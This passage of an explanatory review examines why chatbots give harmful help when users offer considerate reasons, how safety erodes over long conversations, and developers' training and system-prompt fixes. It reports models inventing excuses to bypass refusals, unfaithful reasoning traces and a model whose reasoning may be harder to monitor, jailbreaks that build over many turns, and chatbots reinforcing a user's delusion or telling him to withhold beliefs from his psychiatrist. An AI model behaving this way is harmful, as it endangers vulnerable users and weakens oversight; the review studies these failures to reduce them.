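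The labels made models engage more but did not reliably lower the risk in their replies, and sometimes may have raised it. The protocol consistently lowered the risk and also reduced refusals. If the models' main problem had been a failure to identify what the posts were about, the labels should have made the replies safer. Identifying that someone is suicidal is evidently not enough for a model to respond safely.

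This result is limited evidence about harmful help. The posts disclosed distress and mostly didn't ask for anything dangerous, several of the models were small, and each gave a single reply. Many posts came from a forum for people with suicidal thoughts, so the labels may have been redundant. Goel and colleagues found that the most common fault in replies to the posts alone was inattention to what the person had disclosed, which partly supports the view that models miss things.

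The gap between recognising and refusing is widest in the misconduct study. Meguimtsop and Acuna asked the same eight models, in a separate conversation, whether fulfilling each request would involve misconduct. For the most disguised requests, the models answered yes 91% of the time but refused only 33% of the time when asked to fulfil them. Across all the misconduct requests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 assisted with 5.9% of those it recognised as misconduct, the lowest share of any model, and GPT-4o assisted with 72.5%, the highest.

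A direct question about misconduct draws attention to it, so the models may not have detected the problem while doing the task. They also labelled about a quarter of the harmless requests as misconduct, so some of the 91% probably reflects general suspicion. Even so, models plainly have the knowledge to refuse many requests that they fulfil. Something else must lead them to comply. A considerate reason is one possibility, but a general tendency to complete whatever task the user sets would produce much the same results.

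### Benign reasons that models invent

*Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2026) found that some models, after training unrelated to safety, supply their own excuses for harmful requests when the user offers none. The paper uses the term "self-jailbreaking" for a model reasoning its way past its refusal training even though the user has not tried to deceive it.

A developer takes an ordinary chat model that refuses harmful requests and trains it further on worked solutions to mathematics, science or coding problems, so that it learns to reason at length before answering. Someone then asks the new model for a plan to steal shoppers' card details. Its reasoning trace first identifies this as a serious crime, then raises the possibility that the user is a security professional who wants to test a shop's defences. The model then writes the plan.

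Models also reasoned that a request was hypothetical, educational or for a story, listed good outcomes that might follow from helping, or speculated about legal exceptions. Only some of these rationales are considerate. The imagined security professional protects shoppers, and good outcomes may benefit others, but a model that assumes the user is writing fiction is only assuming that the harm isn't real.

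To measure how often this happened, Yong and Bach gave reasoning models from several families 313 plainly harmful requests. The models were small by current standards, with between 0.6 billion and 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). A separate model rated how harmful each final answer was. The original chat models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of the requests, while the versions trained to reason did so for 60% to 95%.

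GPT-5 then searched the reasoning traces for invented justifications. The researchers tested it on 250 traces they had labelled by hand. It was right about 94% of the traces it flagged and caught 93% of those it should have flagged. Between 20% and 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model, came after at least one such justification.

The models could still identify harmful requests. In more than 85% of the cases with an invented justification, the trace also correctly identified the request as harmful or illegal. When asked directly, the reasoning models for which Yong and Bach report results classified 95% to 99% of the requests as unsafe. One of the models, s1.1, was trained to reason on only about 1,000 examples. The researchers found none of the typical phrases, such as "maybe the user", in that training data, so the model had not copied its justifications from there.

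### What the invented reasons do inside the model

To find out what these sentences do, Yong and Bach looked at the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. Comparing activations from compliant replies and refusals gave them a direction associated with compliance. They built another direction for the model's estimate of how harmful a request is. They could then score a new activation by how far it points along each direction.

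One experiment used 102 cases in which the model had written an invented justification. The model rewrote only that sentence, with all the earlier reasoning unchanged, until it contained no invented justification. The original sentences raised the compliance score by 3.1 and lowered the perceived-harm score by 2.9, while the replacements changed them by only −0.2 and 0.1. Because everything before the sentence was the same, the justification itself probably caused the shift.

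In another experiment, they left the justification in place and pushed the model back towards perceiving the request as harmful. They did this by replacing the activation h with h + αv, where v is now the perceived-harm direction and α sets the strength of the push. Without a push, the model outlined how to carry out the request about 90% of the time. Refusals became more common as α increased. How harmful the model perceives a request to be therefore affects whether it answers, even after it has produced a justification for helping.

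To fix this, Yong and Bach retrained s1.1 from the original chat model, adding only 50 examples of careful reasoning about unsafe requests to the roughly 1,000 science and mathematics examples. The resulting model refused more than 95% of harmful requests on two safety benchmarks and kept its scores in mathematics and science. Invented excuses still appeared in the traces of about 37% of its safe replies, but the model no longer acted on them.

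These results apply most directly to small, openly available models whose developers added reasoning without adding safety examples. Leading companies train for both reasoning and safety, so their models are unlikely to fail this badly on plainly harmful requests. The 50 examples may also help less with the harder cases in earlier sections, where the considerate reason might be true and a flat refusal might be wrong. A model can learn fairly easily that no security professional needs a plan for stealing card details, but advice on sterile injecting technique does protect some of the people who ask for it.

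### When a stated reason is the cause

A reasoning trace is faithful if it reports what produced the answer. Experiments on ordinary questions suggest that traces are not always faithful. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions and examined cases in which a model had changed its answer to match the hint. The hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace in 25% of these cases and in DeepSeek R1's in 39%. In the other cases, the trace contained a different justification for the answer.

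Iván Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) looked for rationalisation without planting any hints. They asked models whether one thing was larger than another, and separately whether the second was larger than the first. Some models answered yes to both, with a plausible argument each time, or no to both. Rates of this kind of rationalisation ranged from 13% for GPT-4o mini to 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned before answering. All these models are old now, and factual questions are very different from a plea about someone's family, but the two studies suggest that a user's story may sway a model that never mentions it, and that a model may also cite a story that didn't affect its answer.

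Researchers can address this uncertainty by altering the trace. Tamera Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut traces short or inserted mistakes, then checked whether the final answer changed. If it didn't, the model had not been relying on that part of its reasoning. How much the answers depended on the trace varied widely between tasks, so a test on arithmetic can't show whether a considerate reason affects a reply about drugs.

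By this standard, the invented justifications in Yong and Bach's experiments look like partial causes of the harmful answers. Replacing them changed the model's internal scores, which affect whether it refuses. But between 40% and 80% of the harmful answers had no detected justification, so a justification often wasn't necessary. It wasn't sufficient after the safety training, when many replies contained one and were still safe.

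Some evidence also suggests that the willingness to help came before the excuse. In s1.1, the compliance score was already high at the last word of the harmful request, before the model had written any reasoning, whereas the original chat model's score at that point was strongly negative. Training had made the model inclined to comply, and the excuse then pushed it further. Similarly, a person who has half decided to do something may look for a good reason to do it. The reason is partly a rationalisation, but they might have stopped without it.

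The same could be true when a model withholds a drug dose but gives related details, citing harm reduction. Reading the reasoning trace may not show whether that reason produced the details, because Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 is among its most capable models at controlling what its reasoning contains. Anthropic took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Deleting the harm-reduction sentence from the trace and letting the model continue would be a better test.

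If a considerate reason leads a model to give harmful detail, teaching the model why that reason fails should reduce the detail. If the model was going to help anyway, it will probably find another reason, and developers would do better to reduce its readiness to comply.

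## How safety judgments change over long conversations

In August 2025, the month Adam Raine's parents sued the company, OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones. As a conversation grows, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly point someone to a suicide hotline when they first mention wanting to die, but many messages later give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI published no figures with this statement, so it is unclear how often this happened or how long the conversations were.

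A model rereads the conversation each time it answers, up to a limit called the context window, so earlier messages can affect its reply. Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) note in *"AI Psychosis" in Context* that the original ChatGPT could take in only about 3,000 words, so older messages soon dropped out of view. Some models can now read more than a million tokens (words or pieces of words), and something a user confessed last month may still affect a reply today. Several teams have tested how this affects safety. Most found that replies become less safe as a conversation goes on, but some models became safer, and length alone rarely explains the change.

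### Repeated chances to fail

Safety scores can differ widely between short and long tests. On suicide and self-harm, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 99.30% through the API for single messages that posed a risk, but 60% for whole conversations.

Some of that gap comes from repetition alone. If each reply failed independently at the single-message rate of 0.7%, the chance of at least one failure in n replies would be

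1 − 0.993^n

For 40 replies this is about 25%.

Real failures probably aren't independent. If they cluster in a few conversations, fewer conversations contain a failure at the same average error rate. In the extreme case, where a conversation fails at every reply or at none, only 0.7% of conversations would contain a failure.

Even if each reply passed or failed independently, repetition alone would lower the pass rate to 60% only after about 73 replies. For the pass rate to fall that far in 20 replies, the model would have to fail on about 2.5% of replies, more than three times its failure rate on single messages. So unless Anthropic's conversations were very long, something besides repetition lowered the score.

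That isn't necessarily drift, because the longer test measures whether the model behaved appropriately, not only whether it facilitated harm. A reply that validates someone's fear of hospitals might pass on its own but cause the whole conversation to fail. So the 60% doesn't mean the model gave dangerous help in the other 40% of conversations.

Drift would show up as a rise or fall in f(t), the chance of an unsafe reply to a particular message sent at turn t. Repetition produces failures even if f(t) stays flat. To measure drift, a tester has to send the same message at different turns, because a user who asks for worse things at turn 30 than at turn 3 will get more bad replies even from a model whose standards haven't changed.

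Anthropic's reviewers noticed two patterns in multi-turn conversations. Sometimes the model helped before the user's intent was clear, so it had already given the details by the time the danger became apparent. This is an early mistake, and the model may have applied the same standard throughout. At other times the model relaxed a limit it had already set, which is drift unless the user had since given it a good reason to answer.

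### When the user keeps asking

The steepest declines in safety come from conversations in which the user keeps pursuing a harmful request. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, tested three openly available models on two such requests, one for specialised medical advice and one about building weapons. A second copy of each model played the user, and a classifier labelled every reply safe or unsafe. They ran 2,500 conversations of the longest length for each combination of model and request.

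Between 85% and 100% of first replies were safe, depending on the model and the request. By the sixth reply the range was 38% to 61%, and by the 51st it was 15% to 44%. (Salmani and Lewis count messages from both sides, so they call these depths 1, 11 and 101.)

Most of the decline in safety happened early. On the weapons request, the share of safe replies from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B fell from 100% to 55% over the first six replies, then to 38% over the next 45. If the model had kept giving in at the early rate and never gone back to refusing, fewer than 1% of its replies would have been safe by the end. Either it kept refusing in some conversations, or it often went back to refusing after giving in.

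Increasingly explicit requests don't seem to account for the decline. The classifier rated more of the simulated user's messages as safe later in the conversation, while the replies kept getting worse. But Salmani and Lewis acknowledge that a mildly worded follow-up can pursue the same aim, and they don't claim that length alone caused the decline. They also withheld the conversations to prevent misuse, so outsiders can't see whether the simulated user persuaded the models with considerate reasons or simply repeated itself.

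Most people in distress don't behave like this simulated user. *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated test, SIM-VAIL, with simulated users who are more like them. The test combined five conditions, including depression and mania, with six aims, such as seeking permission for something risky or playing down symptoms, to create 30 simulated users. Nine chatbots each talked to every user three times, for a total of 810 conversations of at most ten exchanges. A separate model scored every reply from 1 to 10 for concerning behaviour.

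The scores tended to rise as conversations went on, more steeply for users with mania or psychosis than for those with depression. Individual conversations varied a lot, however. Some stayed safe throughout, some worsened gradually, and others worsened after the first exchange and stayed that way. In the rest, the scores rose and then fell.

The loops in the title are exchanges in which the chatbot's support makes the user's problem worse. For example, a depressed user expresses hopelessness, and the chatbot calls their wish to withdraw understandable. The user feels seen and withdraws further, which gives the chatbot more to sympathise with. This can happen without the chatbot giving any operational detail. Weilnhammer and colleagues barred their simulated users from asking for step-by-step instructions for self-harm, violence or crime, so their results are more informative about encouragement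 than about dangerous information.

SIM-VAIL can't measure drift precisely, because the simulated user writes each message in response to the last reply and the later messages may be harder to handle. The simulated user could also end a conversation once the chatbot had broken a rule, which could hide drift by removing some of the worst conversations from the later averages.

*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu et al., 2026) used messages from real conversations to test whether newer models break rules of social conduct, such as those against flattering users or presenting themselves as a substitute for human company. Its multi-turn set has 229 conversations of two to five turns. Grok-4.7, the best of the 16 models tested on that set, broke 20.1% of the rules checked, up from 13.8% on opening messages. GPT-6 Astra's rate rose from 19.2% to 24.0%.

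This rise probably isn't drift, since more replies give a model more chances to break a rule, and that could easily produce the whole rise. Huang and colleagues count a rule as broken if any reply in the conversation breaks it. A model that broke 13.8% of the rules in each of two independent replies would break about 26% of them at least once, which is more than Grok-4.7 did. They also chose conversations in which ChatGPT had behaved well at first and misbehaved later, so the later messages were known to cause trouble. The comparison is rough because the opening messages came from a different set.

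Longer conversations changed how some models compared. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked 6th on opening messages but 14th in the multi-turn test, mainly because it flattered users and imitated human speech more often. A developer who chose a model by its opening replies could therefore choose badly, even if no model's behavior drifts during a conversation.

### The same message after different histories

Nicholls and colleagues, at the City University of New York and King's College London, gave five models the same test messages after different amounts of one earlier conversation. In that conversation, one of the researchers played Lee, a depressed and isolated man who gradually comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. He talked to an early version of GPT-5, which went along with the belief, named itself Anima and claimed to be conscious. The five models received the test messages after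 none, 50 or all 116 turns, with the earlier replies presented as their own.

Human raters scored the new replies for risk on a scale from 0 to 3. GPT-4o averaged 0.77 with no history, 1.50 after 50 turns and 2.12 after 116. Gemini 3 Pro's average rose from 0.90 to 2.08. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 1.65 even with no history.

Two models instead became safer as the conversation went on. GPT-5.2 Instant's risk score fell from 0.33 to 0.04 after 50 turns, and its score for safe behaviour, such as expressing concern or suggesting outside help, rose from 1.71 to 2.71. Claude Opus 4.5 also became safer overall, although it became slightly less safe between 50 and 116 turns. When GPT-5.2 knew nothing about Lee, it suggested ways to test the simulation at his request. After 50 turns, it refused the same request and told him that his interpretations were becoming fixed in a way that could put him at risk.

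A long conversation can therefore help a model by giving it more evidence. A single message about simulated reality may come from a philosophy student, but 50 turns with Lee make that unlikely. The study is small, with one reply for each combination of model, history and message, and all five models now have successors. It also tested only a history full of delusions, and 50 turns about gardening might have had no effect.

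In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) used real transcripts instead of an invented user. They had current models answer messages from 18 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of its replies. When given 350 more earlier messages, it failed in 41.1%. The two figures don't cover exactly the same messages, because only the longer conversations have that much history.

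A model can fail to discourage self-harm without helping with it. In the main test, which used up to 20 messages of history, GPT-5.4 never facilitated self-harm, and longer histories didn't clearly increase how often it facilitated harm of any kind. The automatic grader agreed with human judgments only about 78% of the time, so small differences are weak evidence. On this evidence, the model's replies become less protective before it starts giving dangerous help.

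A model may also become worse at noticing danger. In *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation*, Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues (2026) inserted 400 statements into transcripts of therapy sessions and synthetic conversations, at points up to 200 turns in. Forty-nine models and eight clinicians were asked to identify which of the statements expressed suicidal thoughts. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, and the models made 1.4 million judgments.

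The score was F1, which combines precision P, the share of flagged statements that were really suicidal, with recall R, the share of suicidal statements that were flagged:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A perfect score is 1. The clinicians averaged 0.86 both at the start of a conversation and after 200 turns. Scores fell in every model family as conversations got longer. Larger and newer models did better but still declined. At 200 turns, eight of the nine proprietary models still scored higher than the clinicians.

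Kalinich and colleagues tested the 12 best models on conversations of up to 1,500 turns and found that the content of the conversation mattered as well as its length. An adversarial history impaired detection the most. These results cover only detection, and a model that recognises suicidal thoughts may still answer badly. Goel and colleagues found that labelling such content did not reliably make replies safer.

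Nearly all these studies tested the models through the API. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares API replies with consumer chat app replies over 20-turn conversations, because most people use the apps, which are rarely tested. The difference may be large. When Moore and colleagues reran GPT-4o through the API, it showed delusion-related behaviour in 50% of the relevant replies, compared with 86% in the original transcripts. This gap may partly reflect that they deliberately picked conversations that went badly and that not all of the originals came from GPT-4o, but the apps' instructions and memory of earlier chats may also have contributed.

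### Diluted instructions

Researchers have proposed several explanations for drift, and more than one may be right. The simplest is that a long conversation dilutes the instructions at its start. When a model generates a token, it weighs all the earlier tokens, and in the standard design the weights add up to 1. If every token had equal weight, a 500-token instruction would carry half the total weight in a conversation of 1,000 tokens and less than 2% in one of 30,000. Real models don't weigh tokens equally, and developers train them to give instructions priority, so the actual loss may be much smaller.

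Kenneth Li and colleagues (2024) found that Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 drifted away from their system prompts within eight rounds of conversation, and traced part of the effect to this weighting. Both models are very old now.

More recently, Kalinich and colleagues found that repeating the instructions late in a therapy transcript raised the median F1 by 0.12 and recovered 89% of the loss. This suggests that forgetting the instructions contributed to the decline. With an adversarial history, however, the same reminder recovered only 38%. Dilution also can't explain why the content of a conversation matters, since a thousand words on any subject push the instructions equally far back.

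This explanation is also hard to apply to refusals, because the models in that experiment were following written instructions for a classification task. A model's tendency to refuse comes largely from training, which changes the network itself rather than adding text to the context. A long conversation can dilute the influence of a system prompt, but if trained refusals weaken too, something in the conversation must be counteracting them.

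### Consistency with earlier replies

A model's own earlier replies could make it more likely to give in to harmful requests. A network that has learned to continue text tends to continue the patterns in that text, including a pattern of giving in. Cem Anil and colleagues (2024) showed this by filling the context window with invented exchanges in which an assistant answered harmful questions. The more of these exchanges the context contained, the more likely the model was to answer a harmful question itself. Mark Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft (2024) showed that a user can also draw out harmful answers gradually, by starting with harmless questions and building on the model's own answers.

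The decline that Salmani and Lewis measured fits this explanation, since the replies kept getting worse while the user's messages became milder. But conversation length also has an effect apart from the pattern of bad replies. When Moore and colleagues estimated that effect separately from how often earlier replies had shown the same behaviour, another 100 messages still raised delusion-related behaviour by about four percentage points and lowered the rate of discouraging harm by about the same amount.

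A model can also stop giving harmful replies partway through a conversation. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 read up to 116 turns in which they had apparently encouraged Lee's delusion, then stopped encouraging it. GPT-5.2 apologised for not having redirected him earlier.

When a model makes concessions for considerate reasons, each one risks making the next easier to justify. In the invented party conversation, the model gave timings at turn 9 and an amount at turn 12. It could justify the second concession on the grounds that the timings were safe only with the right amount. A tester could check whether the first concession mattered by replacing the reply at turn 9 with a refusal, keeping the discussion of the friend, and measuring how often the model still gives an amount.

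### Accumulated sympathy

Someone who has confided in a chatbot for weeks has given it many reasons to be kind. By then, a refusal may seem like a betrayal, and a warm, agreeable answer fits the conversation better. This explanation requires only that affectionate and distressed messages make accommodating replies more likely, not that the model feels anything.

Some evidence suggests that warmth makes models less accurate. Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) trained several models to sound warmer and found that their error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points. The warmer models were also more likely to agree with a false belief, especially when the user sounded sad. But the researchers produced this warmth by training, so the result isn't evidence that warmth builds up during a conversation.

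*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models with the same 30 messages, sent one a day, from a simulated user who begins with stress and poor sleep and slides towards psychosis. Four of the models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, never recognised a mental health problem. As the user got worse, these four offered less factual explanation and more emotional support. DeepSeek-V3, another of the four, mentioned professional help on day 3 and never again, which is consistent with OpenAI's hotline example.

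Accumulated sympathy would produce this pattern, but the measurement is weak. The four raters often disagreed about how much emotional support a reply contained. The script also grew more alarming every day, so the models may have been responding to the latest message rather than to the relationship. Sterna and colleagues didn't send the last message on its own for comparison.

Other results suggest that warmth and safety can go together. Nicholls and colleagues rated GPT-4o the least warm of their five models, yet it became very risky. After the full conversation history, Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest warmth score in the study and remained one of the two safest models. In the 30-day experiment, the same Claude model often reassured the user but still advised him on 23 days to step away from the chatbot.

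The type of closeness may matter more than the amount. In SIM-VAIL, concerning behaviour rose earlier and more sharply when users tried to make the chatbot their main source of comfort. A model that accepts this role can easily justify keeping users talking and avoiding upsetting them. To separate sympathy from the other explanations, a tester would have to vary only how affectionate a conversation is, keeping its facts and length the same.

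### Requests split into parts

A user can also get dangerous help by asking for it in pieces, deliberately or not. Suppose a model declines any message whose risk exceeds 1 on some made-up scale. It would answer ten messages with a risk of 0.2 each, although their total risk is 2. The model's standard stays the same throughout, so this isn't drift, but someone who reads only the opening refusal and the final answer couldn't tell the difference.

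A worried friend may ask separately what an overdose looks like, how long a drug lasts and whether food makes a difference, and each question sounds caring. The viewpoint article *It is the journey not the destination* argues that risk often builds across an extended dialogue, with no single tipping point. On that view, a person can get worse without the chatbot writing anything overtly unsafe, and tests that score only the end of a short script will miss the decline.

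There is limited direct evidence on how much splitting a harmful request across turns helps an attacker. Nathaniel Li and colleagues (2024) had people attack protected models over several turns, and they succeeded with more than 70% of the harmful requests. Automated single-message attacks had succeeded less than 10% of the time against the same protections. The result shows that several turns help an attacker, but it doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from splitting, because the attackers used a variety of tactics.

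Some models resist becoming more permissive during long conversations. Anthropic's reviewers found in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 often judged the conversation as a whole instead of each message separately. A model that does this can notice what a series of questions adds up to and may become stricter as the conversation goes on.

Judging the whole conversation can also make a model too cautious. A nurse who asks ten ordinary questions about overdoses may look more alarming than one who asks a single question. On day 3 of the 30-day experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 urged the user to stop talking to it, though he had reported only stress, a bad night's sleep and worries about being watched through his devices. Sterna and colleagues consider this premature because the model left little room to explain or reassure. A user like him might not mention his worries again.

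### Whether considerate reasons gain force with length

None of these experiments varied both the user's reason and the length of the conversation, so they don't show that considerate reasons become more persuasive over time. To test this, researchers would need four versions of a conversation, two short and two long. One version of each length would include a considerate reason, and the other would have a neutral sentence in its place. Researchers could then check whether the reason makes a bigger difference in the long conversation.

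Whether a considerate reason has more effect in a long conversation can depend on how the tester measures the effect. Suppose that in a short conversation the model gives dangerous detail 5% of the time with a neutral sentence and 10% with a considerate reason, and that in a long one the rates are 20% and 40%. The reason adds 5 percentage points in the short conversation and 20 in the long one, but it doubles the rate in both, so its effect grows in absolute terms but not in relative terms. Researchers should choose between these measures before they run the test.

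The closest evidence is a pattern in Gemini 3 Pro's replies that Nicholls and colleagues call "harm reduction within the frame". When Lee's message about stopping his psychiatric medication came with no conversation history, the model recommended involving his prescriber and warned that his new sense of clarity might be a symptom. After 50 turns, it still gave the safe advice to keep taking the medication, but its reason now depended on his delusion. It said the medication would protect his ability to record glitches in the simulation.

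The same kind of reasoning led to harmful advice when other people were involved. After the full conversation history, Gemini told Lee not to describe his beliefs in detail to his psychiatrist. It also refused to write a letter explaining the simulation to his family, saying they might try to have him treated, which it presented as a threat to him. Like Gemini, GPT-5.2 declined to write that letter and claimed to be looking after Lee, but it drafted another in which he told his family that he was frightened and needed their support.

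Gemini's argument about the family would have made no sense in reply to a first message. A long conversation can supply considerate reasons that weren't available at the start, but that doesn't mean repeating a reason makes it more powerful. A user who mentions a worried sister at turn 5, a firm decision at turn 6 and a sleepless night at turn 20 has given three reasons by turn 21. If the model then provides harmful help, it may be responding to the number of reasons, to the newest one or to none of them. A tester could start to separate these possibilities by moving the mention of the sister from turn 5 to turn 20 and changing nothing else.

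## Training and instructions meant to prevent it

A developer can make harmful help less likely by training the model to answer differently or by writing rules into the system prompt. Training changes the model wherever people use it, but it takes time and can have side effects. A system prompt works immediately, but only in products that include it. Anthropic's results from 2026 suggest that its consumer app relies heavily on the system prompt in conversations about suicide, self-harm and drugs.

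### Rewarding better replies

In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to sample conversations, a grader scores them, and the developer adjusts the model to make replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader is usually another model that has learned from people's judgments. In a late 2025 post on user wellbeing, Anthropic said it uses this method to reward Claude for appropriate answers about suicide and self-harm. The company decides what counts as appropriate from people's feedback and from data it generates to match Claude's intended character. In-house experts advise on sensitive conversations.

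This training teaches only what the grader notices. If the grader rewards a caring tone and misses a dangerous detail further down, the model learns to write such replies. If the grader scores each reply without the rest of the conversation, the reward can't teach the model to keep a limit it set at turn 3 when it replies at turn 30.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes an October 2025 update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies about psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on AI, and used them to train the model and measure the results. More than 170 clinicians helped, for example by writing ideal replies or rating the model's replies.

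On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, an automatic grader found that 91% of the updated model's replies followed the guides, up from 77%. Failures fell by about 60% in this test, and OpenAI estimated that they fell by 65% in real use. Clinicians also found 52% fewer undesired answers than from the older GPT-4o, but they agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time. Many clinicians might therefore still object to particular replies, even though the model follows OpenAI's guides closely.

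Two months earlier, OpenAI had acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. For the update, it built a new test from realistic long conversations that were likely to go wrong, and estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable. In the announcement, OpenAI doesn't say whether this is the rate per reply or per conversation. If replies were 95% reliable and failures were independent, about half of 14-reply conversations would contain a failure.

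OpenAI also changed the ChatGPT app so that it moved sensitive conversations from other models to a safer one and suggested breaks during long sessions. A break may give an impulse time to fade. Switching brings in a better-trained model partway through, but that model has to continue from the first one's replies.

### Recovering when a conversation has gone wrong

Most tests start with an empty conversation, so they don't measure whether a model can stop after it has begun giving harmful help. Anthropic tested this with real conversations about mental health struggles, suicide or self-harm that users had shared through the app's feedback button. Older Claude models had written the replies, some of which were inappropriate. Newer models then continued the conversations from partway through, with the earlier replies presented as their own. This technique, called prefilling, makes it harder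 for a model to change direction because models tend to stay consistent with what they appear to have said.

When continuing conversations that had already gone badly, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 73%, compared with 36% for the earlier Opus 4.1. In ordinary multi-turn tests with simulated users, the same models scored 86%, 78% and 56%. Only Opus 4.1 did much worse when continuing a bad conversation. The two tests used different conversations, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that training can reduce the influence of earlier concessions. Anthropic ran both tests without a system prompt, so the prompt can't explain the improvement.

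The models did much worse on a similar test for sycophancy. Opus 4.5 changed course appropriately in 10% of the conversations, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Anthropic had not selected these conversations for bad replies, so some may have needed little correction, but it acknowledged that all the models had significant room for improvement. It explained that Haiku's training had emphasised pushing back against users, which could feel excessive, and that it had reduced this tendency in Opus.

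Together, these results suggest that a model can learn to change course when a conversation is recognisably about suicide and still go along with the user elsewhere. This matters because many of the considerate reasons models give for harmful help come up in conversations that don't look like a crisis, such as the invented party example.

Both companies have since replaced these models, Anthropic with Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 and Claude Fable 5.2 in November, and OpenAI with its GPT-6 series. At least one intermediate OpenAI model still did worse in longer conversations. GPT-5.4 more often failed to discourage self-harm when Moore and colleagues gave it an extra 350 messages of history.

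### Reasoning from written rules

A model that learns to refuse from examples has to work out the underlying rule for itself. In 2024, Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, which teaches a model the text of the rules and how to reason from it. The training has four steps:

1. A model with the relevant safety rules in its prompt answers many requests, using its reasoning trace to work out which rules apply.
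2. A second model, which also has the rules, scores these answers, and the developers keep only the good ones.
3. The developers remove the rules from the prompts and train the model on the remaining examples, so that it learns to recall the rules without seeing them.
4. Reinforcement learning then rewards answers that follow the rules. At this stage the grader doesn't see the reasoning trace, because rewarding the trace could teach the model to write reasoning that merely looks good.

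Guan and colleagues found that OpenAI's o1, which they had trained this way, resisted attempts to get around its safeguards better than GPT-4o did and refused fewer harmless requests. Both models are now old. Unlike o1, GPT-4o didn't reason before answering, so the written rules may not account for the whole improvement.

A model that reasons from rules can check whether a considerate reason for helping is relevant. If the rule is to withhold drug amounts even from someone who will take the drug anyway, the answer stays the same when a friend will copy the user. A model trained only on example refusals may never have seen that situation in training and may treat it as an exception.

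But reasoning also lets a model argue its way to an exception. The models Yong and Bach studied often did this until the researchers added a few examples of careful safety reasoning to the training. Rules that call for judgment leave more room for such arguments. A model that has to weigh a user's welfare against their autonomy can follow the rule faithfully and still be persuaded to give autonomy too much weight.

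### Judging the reply instead of the request

Refusal training usually teaches a model to decide whether a request is harmful and then either answer fully or decline. This works badly when a worried parent and an abuser send the same words. With GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI introduced safe completions, a form of training that scores what the reply contains. Yuan Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI described the method that month. A grader gives each reply a score for helpfulness, h, and one for safety, s, both between 0 and 1. The reward is

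r = h × s

A dangerous reply therefore receives almost no reward, however helpful it is. A reply that doesn't give the user what they asked for can still get a high helpfulness score (h) if it offers a useful alternative.

Suppose a user asks how much of a drug to take, and replies get these invented scores. A bare refusal scores 1 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.1. A full answer scores 0.05 for safety and 1 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.05. A reply that withholds the amount but explains the signs of an emergency scores 1 for safety and 0.6 for helpfulness, so it earns the highest reward, 0.6. Yuan and colleagues found that the method made models more helpful overall and safer on requests that could serve good or bad purposes. They also found that the remaining unsafe replies were less severe.

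Safe completions could make considerate reasons less effective at justifying harmful help, because a touching story doesn't make a drug dose any less dangerous. But this depends on how the grader scores safety. Suppose the model adds details of a safer injection technique, which raises h from 0.6 to 0.8. If the grader lowers s only from 1 to 0.9, the reward rises from 0.6 to 0.72, and the model learns to include the details. The reward falls only if the grader puts s below 0.75.

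Fable 5.1 gave partial answers when it declined to give a dose and then described how to inject more safely. Anthropic hasn't said that it trains models with safe completions, so the method may have had nothing to do with those replies. They still show how easily a partial answer can look safe. A grader that scores each reply separately would also miss danger that builds up over several acceptable answers.

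### Rules in the system prompt

In June 2026, before releasing Claude Fable 5, Anthropic added a rule about illegal drugs to the system prompt of claude.ai. Under the rule, the model should decline to give specific guidance on doses, timing, ways of taking a drug and drug combinations, even when the user presents the request as preemptive harm reduction. The model should still give information that could save a life in an emergency.

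Under the rule, the model only has to tell whether someone is planning to take a drug or is already in danger, and no longer has to predict what the user will do. Users have little reason to lie about which it is, because first-aid advice is of little use to a person planning to take a drug. In the party conversation, the rule would have blocked both the timings at turn 9 and the amount at turn 12, whatever the user said about the friend. It would still have allowed the advice at the start about what to do if somebody passed out.

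This rule does the most harm to people who are certain to inject drugs tonight. A worker at a needle exchange would teach them cleaner technique, but a model following the rule will probably decline to. Anthropic drew the line between harm reduction and enablement so that a model can apply it without knowing who is asking. That seems reasonable for a consumer app, but it would be a bad choice for a service that knows its clients.

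Anthropic reports that the rule significantly improved the app's single-turn results on drugs, and that training the model to make the same distinction remained a priority. The results of Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 on drug requests showed that Anthropic still hadn't fully done this in September.

Other instructions in the prompt address particular mistakes. The model should not suggest substitutes for self-harm that involve physical discomfort, and should avoid precise diet figures when a conversation shows signs of an eating disorder. The prompt also gives a working eating-disorder helpline in place of one that has closed. The June model could still send people to the closed line when used over the API. A developer can correct a fact like this in a system prompt in minutes, without retraining the model.

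### What the system prompt changes

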